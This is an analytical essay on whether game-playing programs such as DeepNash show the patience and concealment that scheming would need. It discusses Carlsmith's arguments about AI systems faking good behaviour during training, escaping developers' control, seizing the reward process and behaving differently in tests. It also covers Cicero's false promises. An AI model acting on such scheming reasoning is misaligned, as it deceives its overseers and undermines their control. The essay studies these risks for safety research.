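Training can accidentally reward an agent for giving up early games to do better in a later one. In an example from Carlsmith, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the trainers keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that gave up early wins to prepare for that game might beat one that tried to win every time. DeepNash's training did not select agents this way, so it could only learn to wait for gains that came within the same game.

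### Four claims about DeepNash

People could use DeepNash to support at least four claims about deferred payoff, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

DeepNash's play moderately supports the claim that training on the final result alone can produce moves that sacrifice something for a later gain. DeepNash almost certainly received no reward for captures, yet it learned to estimate its chance of winning at about 70% in a position where it was behind in pieces. But DeepMind's team published no position in which DeepNash clearly chose to lose a valuable piece, and the clearest gamble, the chase of the Colonel, risked only a Scout.

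The same 70% estimate is also good evidence that the gain can be knowledge instead of material. It is much weaker evidence that DeepNash would sacrifice pieces for knowledge, because it may have lost them in failed attempts at capture.

Hanabi is a cleaner example. In this cooperative card game, players see their teammates' cards but not their own. Sokota and colleagues used the methods behind Ataraxos to build programs that play it. On each turn, a player can give a teammate a limited hint about their cards, discard a card, or try to add one to the stacks that determine the score. A hint takes up a turn and scores nothing, so it is worth giving only for what the teammate learns. The programs set new records in the two- to five-player versions, which they could hardly have done without giving hints. The payoff may come very soon, though, since a teammate can often use a hint on their next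 turn.

The evidence that DeepNash conceals pieces for much of a game is weak. The rules allow it, but the team didn't report how long DeepNash's pieces stayed unrevealed. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because a piece can stay hidden without DeepNash trying to hide it. A Bomb in a back corner might remain unrevealed for 300 moves because nobody attacks it.

To show that a program is concealing a piece, researchers would need cases in which it gives something up to keep the piece's identity secret. DeepNash may have done this when it had its General leave the Captain alone, but that was a decision on a single turn. Ataraxos tends to save its Scouts, which might also be concealment.

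The best-supported claim is that none of this behavior requires search during training. DeepNash and Ataraxos both trained without it. The team's Barrage program beat leading players without searching during its matches either. The programs could still plan inside their networks, as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban program seems to do.

### A long game doesn't imply a long delay

An average Stratego game lasts 381 moves. That length sets an upper limit on the delay between a loss and the gain it leads to in such a game, but it doesn't measure how far ahead DeepNash could look.

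*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* reports how long the payoff took in only one of its examples. In that example, a Scout could pass for the Spy, and DeepNash's Major captured a Lieutenant "a few steps later". The paper doesn't report when DeepNash first benefited from knowing the enemy's strongest pieces, or whether hiding the General gained it anything.

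Keeping a piece hidden for 200 moves might not show that a program can wait 200 moves for a reward, because the secret may be useful all along. For example, hiding a General might be worth 0.2 points on every move because it makes enemy Colonels more cautious. Or it might be worth nothing until move 200, when the General springs an ambush worth 40 points. Both are worth 40 points in total, but a program that could foresee only the next 50 moves would count 10 points for the first and none for the second. If hiding the General meant giving up 5 points, the program would hide it only in the first case.

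An observer who saw only that the General stayed hidden couldn't tell whether the benefit of hiding it was steady or delayed. Keeping a piece's identity secret in Stratego probably brings some of both, so a long period of hiding is weak evidence of planning far ahead.

### What the game leaves out

DeepNash's only aim was winning, which was exactly what training rewarded, and giving up a piece served that aim. A schemer would instead stop pursuing its own aims directly for a while and do what its trainers reward, so its training score might not suffer at all. Stratego can't show whether training would leave a system with an aim of its own, because DeepNash's developers had no reason to look for one and the game gives few ways for one to appear.

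DeepNash's payoff also doesn't depend on anything that happens after the game ends. Carlsmith argues that a schemer's payoff would usually have to come after training can no longer change the system's aims, for example because the system has escaped its developers' control. He imagines a GPT-6 that never gets a chance to escape, followed two models later by a GPT-8 that does. GPT-6 would gain from behaving well only if this somehow made GPT-8 more likely to share its aims. DeepNash faced no such problem in its matches, because the same network that hid the General on move 20 could use it on move 200.

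Training could also change a schemer's aims while it waits. Suppose a system behaves well so that it can make paperclips later. A version that wanted staples would behave just as well, so training might turn one into the other. If the first system expected this, it would have much less reason to wait. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how much a system's aims would drift, but a Stratego player never has to consider the possibility.

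DeepNash's bluffing also differs in its target. DeepNash bluffed an opponent in a game where both sides expect bluffing, whereas Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) discusses AI models that deceive their designers or users about their intentions. DeepNash's developers could see all its pieces and the probability it gave to every move, and training did not reward it for misleading them.

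DeepNash also learned from the results of about 5.5 billion games. A system planning to take power from people would probably have no past successes to learn from, so it would have to work out from general knowledge that waiting was worthwhile. DeepNash's training gives almost no evidence about whether a system could do this.

Carlsmith raises another difficulty for schemers that doesn't apply to bluffing. A schemer has to use some computation to work out that it should behave well for now, while a system that simply wanted to do the task could use that computation on the task. In his rough example, a network can take 10,000 steps in a row for each input and uses 10 of them, or 0.1%, to decide to scheme. If training is demanding enough, it might favor a network that skips those steps. One of the pressures toward scheming is that a schemer can have a simpler goal. Carlsmith thinks the pressure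 against the extra computation is probably stronger, but that both may be too small to matter.

In Stratego, computing how to disguise a Scout helps a network win, so training favors networks that do it. DeepNash's bluffs therefore can't show whether training would preserve reasoning that doesn't improve the score, which is Carlsmith's question.

### Does the ability matter whatever the aim?

DeepNash could still matter despite these differences, because a system might learn patience and concealment while pursuing a harmless aim, then use them for a harmful one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats deception as a capability that makes other capabilities more dangerous. A deceptive system that plans well could carry out sophisticated long-term manipulation. If it also understood its situation, it could behave differently in tests than in use.

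Carlsmith gives a more specific version of this argument when he discusses how the length of training episodes might affect scheming. He thinks longer episodes make scheming at least somewhat more likely, because a system trained on them would be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and a schemer needs both skills. But even a month-long episode would put no direct pressure on a system to care about events a trillion years away, and training would still penalize it for giving up reward within the month to gain something later.

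He also points out that a long episode can be dangerous even if the system has no aim beyond it. A system that aimed only for its reward for the month would have reason to help seize control of the reward process if the attempt could succeed within the month. This is the closest parallel with DeepNash, which needed no secret aim to bluff. It had private information and an opponent, and bluffing helped it win the game it was playing.

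On the other side, bluffing is not very surprising in a game that rewards it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says that AI systems, with or without machine learning, can bluff when this is a good strategy for the goals people give them. A programmer could write the solution to the chase game in a few lines of code, and the program would chase Colonels with half of its Scouts. Nobody would take this as a sign that the program might turn against its developers.

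*we need to talk about cicero* discusses Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, which made false promises to human players. The post argues that treating all deception as very bad and equally bad can exaggerate the risks and even increase the risk of deception.

The argument from ability is a good one for systems that can do many things, since a language model that learned to keep a secret in one setting might well keep one in another. DeepNash can't provide evidence of such transfer, because it can only place and move Stratego pieces. It supports an earlier step in the argument, that training on results can produce concealment when concealment helps the system win.

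### How to measure the delay

Researchers could use the public code for Ataraxos to find out how long a Stratego program's gains take to arrive. They can't use DeepNash because its code no longer works.

If researchers marked a hidden General as exposed, the change in the value network's estimate would show how much keeping it hidden was worth in that position, but not when the benefit arrived.

They could learn that by playing the position out many times and revealing the General after different numbers of moves. The win rates in this table are invented to show what the results might look like.

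| When the opponent learns the General's rank | Player's win rate |
|---|---|
| At once | 45% |
| After 20 moves | 46% |
| After 100 moves | 49% |
| Only if play reveals it | 50% |

Here, keeping the General's rank secret raises the win rate by five percentage points, but hiding it for only 20 moves gains just one of them. The other four depend on keeping it hidden for longer. If the win rate had still been 50% when the opponent learned the rank after 20 moves, the secret would have had only short-term value, even in games where the General stayed hidden for 200 moves.

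Distinguishing a difference of one percentage point from chance would take about 20,000 games for each row, or roughly 30 million moves in all. That is feasible because Sokota and colleagues' simulator makes millions of moves a second, although running the network for every move would take much longer. The test would also be slightly biased, because the player wouldn't know that the General was about to be exposed and so couldn't use that piece beforehand, as a person with a warning would.

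Researchers could study sacrifices for information in a similar way, by following what happens after a piece loses to an unrevealed one. Sokota and colleagues have already plotted the network's estimated chance of winning throughout each of Ataraxos's games against Pim Niemeijer. A deferred payoff might appear in such a plot as a fall when the piece is lost, followed by a slow recovery.

But a well-calibrated estimate would include the expected benefit of the information as soon as the battle ended. If v(t) is the estimate after move t, then on average

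v(t + k) = v(t)

for any number of later moves k. A steady rise after these losses would mean that the network had undervalued the information. It wouldn't measure the delay.

Material would be a better guide to the delay. Suppose a Scout attacks a piece that it can't beat, and the player immediately loses 6 points of material while the value estimate stays at 0.10. If the player's material takes an average of 70 moves to catch up with that in similar positions where the player kept the Scout and learned nothing, the payoff took about 70 moves to make up for the loss. The unchanged estimate would show that the exchange was fair by the network's evaluation at the time. This method would miss benefits that never appear as material, such as finding a route to the Flag.

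Another approach is to prevent a behavior and see how much worse the program does. Sahbane (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested two ways to stop an agent from deceiving in simple games. One removed the paths through the game that rewarded deception. The other, called shielding, replaced an unsafe action with a safe one. Both methods stopped the deception, but the shielded agent tended to earn more reward.

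Researchers could add a shield to Ataraxos, a rule that overrides its choice of move, to make its General take every known Captain it can safely capture. If the shielded version won only 47% of its games against the normal one, the freedom to decline those captures would be worth about three percentage points of win rate. The researchers would still need to reveal the General to the opponent in some games to find out how much of that advantage came from keeping its identity secret.

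Generals.io may offer the simplest test, because its rules fix how long a captured castle takes to replace the troops used to capture it (80 to 100 turns). Researchers with access to Straka and colleagues' program could record when it captures castles. If it often did so with 200 turns left and rarely with 50 left, in otherwise similar positions, that would be good evidence that it takes the delay into account.

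### Language-model agents on long tasks

Researchers have more direct evidence of what current AI systems can do over long periods. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this time horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

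METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this result doesn't show how far beyond 16 hours the system could go. The estimates also depend on METR's statistical assumptions. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and METR described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

By this measure, a game of Stratego is short. On the clock that Niemeijer used, a player has less than 25 minutes of thinking time in a game of average length, while the longest tasks in METR's range take a person nearly 40 times as long. The language-model agents also have to handle varied tasks, and they haven't practiced each one billions of times. METR's results are therefore much better evidence that current systems can complete long tasks than DeepNash's games are.

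METR's time horizon doesn't measure deferred payoff. A 16-hour programming job might consist of many small steps that each make visible progress, so an agent could finish it without ever accepting a loss for a later gain. The time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent can keep a secret while it works.

Developers may also have to train such agents for long tasks differently from DeepNash. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system trying to increase a company's profit over a year. If the trainers waited for the profit, each attempt would take a year, whereas DeepNash's training produced hundreds of final results a second. The trainers could instead reward short-term actions they expect to raise profit later. The system would then learn from people's predictions of the payoff, which Carlsmith thinks would be less precise than the real outcome. These predictions would make it harder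 to tell which long-term goal the system had learned.

Developers could also build an agent around an existing language model without training the whole agent on the long-term goal. Carlsmith says that this kind of agent could still behave like a schemer, although it wouldn't fit his definition of one. DeepNash is weak evidence about how either kind of agent would learn to work toward a distant payoff, because its training could use the real result of every game.

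Researchers could measure patience in language-model agents directly by building a delayed gain into the task. For example, an agent with a fixed limit of 16 hours could start work at once or spend the first hour building a tool that saves three hours later. Changing when the saving arrives while keeping its size the same would show how long a delay the agent will accept.
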